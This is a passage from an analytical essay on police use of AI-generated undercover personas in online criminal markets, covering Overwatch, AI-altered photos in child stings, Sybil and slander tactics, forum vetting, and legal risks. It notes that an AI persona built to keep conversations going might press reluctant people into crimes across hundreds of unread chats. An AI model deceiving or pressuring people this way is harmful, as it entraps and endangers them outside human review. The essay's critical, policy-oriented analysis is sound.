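As an illustration, if an officer costs $40 an hour and spends two hours a week maintaining a persona by hand, that persona would cost $4,160 a year, and 20 would cost $83,200. If a model writes the posts and the officer spends five minutes a week checking each account, the 20 would cost about $3,500 a year, plus the price of running the model. However, Hughes and colleagues found that people who ran social media bots still did considerable work to keep platforms from detecting them.

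Posting history is good evidence of honesty only if it costs more to build than a cheat can steal with it. A scammer wouldn't spend $4,160 of labour building a persona by hand to steal $1,000, but he might spend about $170 on an automated one. However, AI doesn't make accounts age any faster, so someone who needs a year-old account next week still has to buy one, steal one or, if he works for the police, take one from a suspect.

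On a forum with 950 genuine long-standing members and 50 false ones, 5% of the established accounts are false. If the number of false accounts grows tenfold to 500, their share rises to 34%. In the earlier model, a criminal with a 1% chance of being exposed by his partner should stop dealing once his chance of being cheated passes about 33%. It makes no difference to him whether scammers or police run the false sellers if they all take his money.

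False personas also hurt honest sellers. Once buyers doubt every long history, a genuine one earns a seller less, so the seller has less reason to protect it by turning down a profitable theft. Easily created false personas could therefore increase cheating even among people who don't use them.

Ratings should be harder to fake than posting history if each one requires a real purchase. But someone who runs a group of false accounts can have them buy from each other and pay only the market's commission. If the commission is 5%, $1,000 of apparently successful sales costs $50.

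### What police have tried

The best-documented police product of this kind is Overwatch, sold by the New York company Massive Blue. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* used public records to show that police departments near the US-Mexico border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Massive Blue advertised "lifelike virtual agents" that could infiltrate criminal networks. The intended targets included "college protesters" as well as suspected drug and human traffickers.

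The software scans social media for possible suspects, then talks to them as an invented person, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. One persona is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Michigan whose parents came from Yemen and who writes in the right dialect of Arabic. Such language skills could matter in criminal markets, where a shared language helps people judge a stranger. A police force with no Russian speakers could create a persona who writes fluent Russian, although a native speaker might still notice something odd.

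Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, reported none after using it for six months at a cost of nearly half a million dollars, though his officers were following a lead in an arson case. *Police use AI bots to pose as trafficking victims online* gives a lower price of $360,000 for the county's contract, which covered up to 50 personas, or $7,200 each if the county used them all. Yuma County, also in Arizona, tried the product and didn't renew.

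Six months may be too short to judge a tool meant for gathering intelligence, but outsiders have had little chance to judge it. When a member of Pinal County's governing board asked how the program worked, the chief deputy told him the details were essentially trade secrets. The county also rejected Koebler's request for the instructions and training materials (*Massive Blue (Pinal County)*). A company was still offering AI personas to police departments across the United States in August 2026, according to Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026).

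Police have had clearer results from AI-generated pictures. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* describes officers who altered photographs of themselves to pose as children without using a real child's picture. In Hartford, a detective put three such images in an advertisement and texted the men who answered. Police arrested three of them when they arrived at a hotel. A Texas officer used the same method in a case that ended with a ten-year sentence. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, reports the arrest of a school maintenance worker who tried to meet a fictitious boy.

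In the Hartford case, police used AI to create the persona's face, but a detective talked to the suspects, who had to believe in the persona only until they reached the hotel. A ransomware operator may ask for references, a deposit and a record of past attacks, then watch a recruit's work for months. Success in child protection cases is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI persona could join a ransomware service.

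No published study has measured the effect of police AI personas on a criminal market, and there is little evidence even on the older tactics. Police have used both slander and Sybil operations against criminal markets, according to the announcement of a University of Oxford talk. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* notes that it is hard to test whether such tactics work. Police seldom reveal which accounts they ran, and researchers can't easily run experiments that involve slandering real drug dealers.

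### Keeping strangers out

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only a central authority that guarantees each person a single identity can stop people from using multiple false identities. A criminal forum could appoint one, but its list of members' real names would be among the most useful things police could seize. Criminals are more likely to rely on partial defences, all of which also burden honest newcomers.

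Larger deposits discourage people from running many personas. At $5,000 each, 20 personas would tie up $100,000, which would deter most scammers and some police forces. But an investigator who needs only one account can probably find $5,000 more easily than a teenager can, so deposits are better at keeping out newcomers than at keeping out patient undercover officers.

Personal vouching is harder to buy, but false accounts can recommend each other. Franklin and colleagues suggested looking for odd patterns of recommendations, such as 50 accounts that praise each other and have few other contacts. A newcomer whose only friends are also new might look just as suspicious. The forum would also have to record who trusts whom, and investigators could learn a lot from that record.

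A cautious sponsor might insist on a video call, but this may not protect him for long, because Hughes and colleagues found forum members discussing faked video as a way to pass identity checks. If they meet in person, the sponsor knows the other party isn't software, but he has to show his face, possibly to a police officer.

Forums can also try to keep police out by demanding proof of past crimes. An undercover officer can't normally rob a company to qualify, and members can check whether an invented victim exists. But a beginner has nothing to show either, so he must give up or commit a crime to get in, which means the rule could cause an extra attack. If police tried to qualify by sharing stolen card numbers, as in the 2007 proposal, they would expose the cards' owners to more thieves.

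Closed groups are best at keeping out strangers, but they cut their members off from new customers and recruits. As a compromise, some drug sellers have left the markets and opened their own shops. Laferrière and Décary-Hétu (2022), in *Examining the Uncharted Dark Web*, identified 108 of these shops and linked their return to the risks of using large markets. A seller with his own shop avoids false reviews on a market and theft by its managers, but a new customer has only the seller's word that he is honest.

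Franklin and colleagues counted the move to closed markets as a benefit because it makes cybercrime harder to enter. That is probably right for casual offenders, but the experienced criminals who remain would be harder for police to reach, with or without AI.

### Entrapment, mistakes and reprisals

Police may generally lie about who they are. Mike Lawlor, a former prosecutor quoted in the article on the Connecticut stings, explains that deception becomes entrapment when police talk someone into a crime he wouldn't otherwise have committed. An officer can wait for a suspect to ask for something illegal, but an AI persona built to keep conversations going might press a reluctant person, and could do so in hundreds of chats before anyone read them.

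Entrapment law mainly protects people whom the state prosecutes. An operation meant only to spread distrust may never reach court, so a judge may never examine what the personas did. Approval in advance therefore matters more than usual. Whoever authorises the operation must decide whom the personas may contact, whether they may take money and when a human must step in. In a Sybil attack, police would take payment for goods they never meant to deliver, which would ordinarily be fraud. Franklin told Computerworld that the legal implications were still unexplored.

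Mistaken identity is another danger. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that a Florida deputy arrested an innocent man, who called the experience "life-ruining". Software that looks for suspects could multiply such errors. If it screens 10,000 people, 100 of them guilty, and correctly classifies 95% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent, it will flag 95 guilty people and 495 innocent ones.

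*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) warns against letting AI create the justification for police action. One of its examples is a US Border Patrol program that scans records of vehicles' movements and flags "suspicious" drivers for officers to stop. A product like Overwatch could make this problem worse, because it picks the suspects and also holds the conversations that seem to confirm its choice.

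Courts also need to know whether the record of a conversation is complete and who or what wrote each message. Criminal Legal News asks whether detectives could leave out parts of Overwatch's logs. In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). A detective in Derbyshire was under criminal investigation over allegations that a chatbot had produced case paperwork.

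Personas can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A bot looking for traffickers may approach their victims, and one sent to watch protesters may discourage lawful protest. Personas can also harm forum members who discuss hacking without committing crimes. People outside the police will use cheap personas too. American officials already complain that amateur stings against suspected child abusers endanger the public and damage investigations (Watford, 2026, *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks*). Amateurs could run similar stings against hackers.

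Slander is the hardest of these tactics to control. Driving buyers away from Honest Harry may send them to a dealer whose drugs are more dangerous. Calling a seller a cheat could provoke someone to publish his real name or make a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to his home, where his family may also be. Calling him an informant is riskier still, especially if a dozen AI-run accounts appear to confirm it. People who believed the accusation may still act on it after police delete those accounts.
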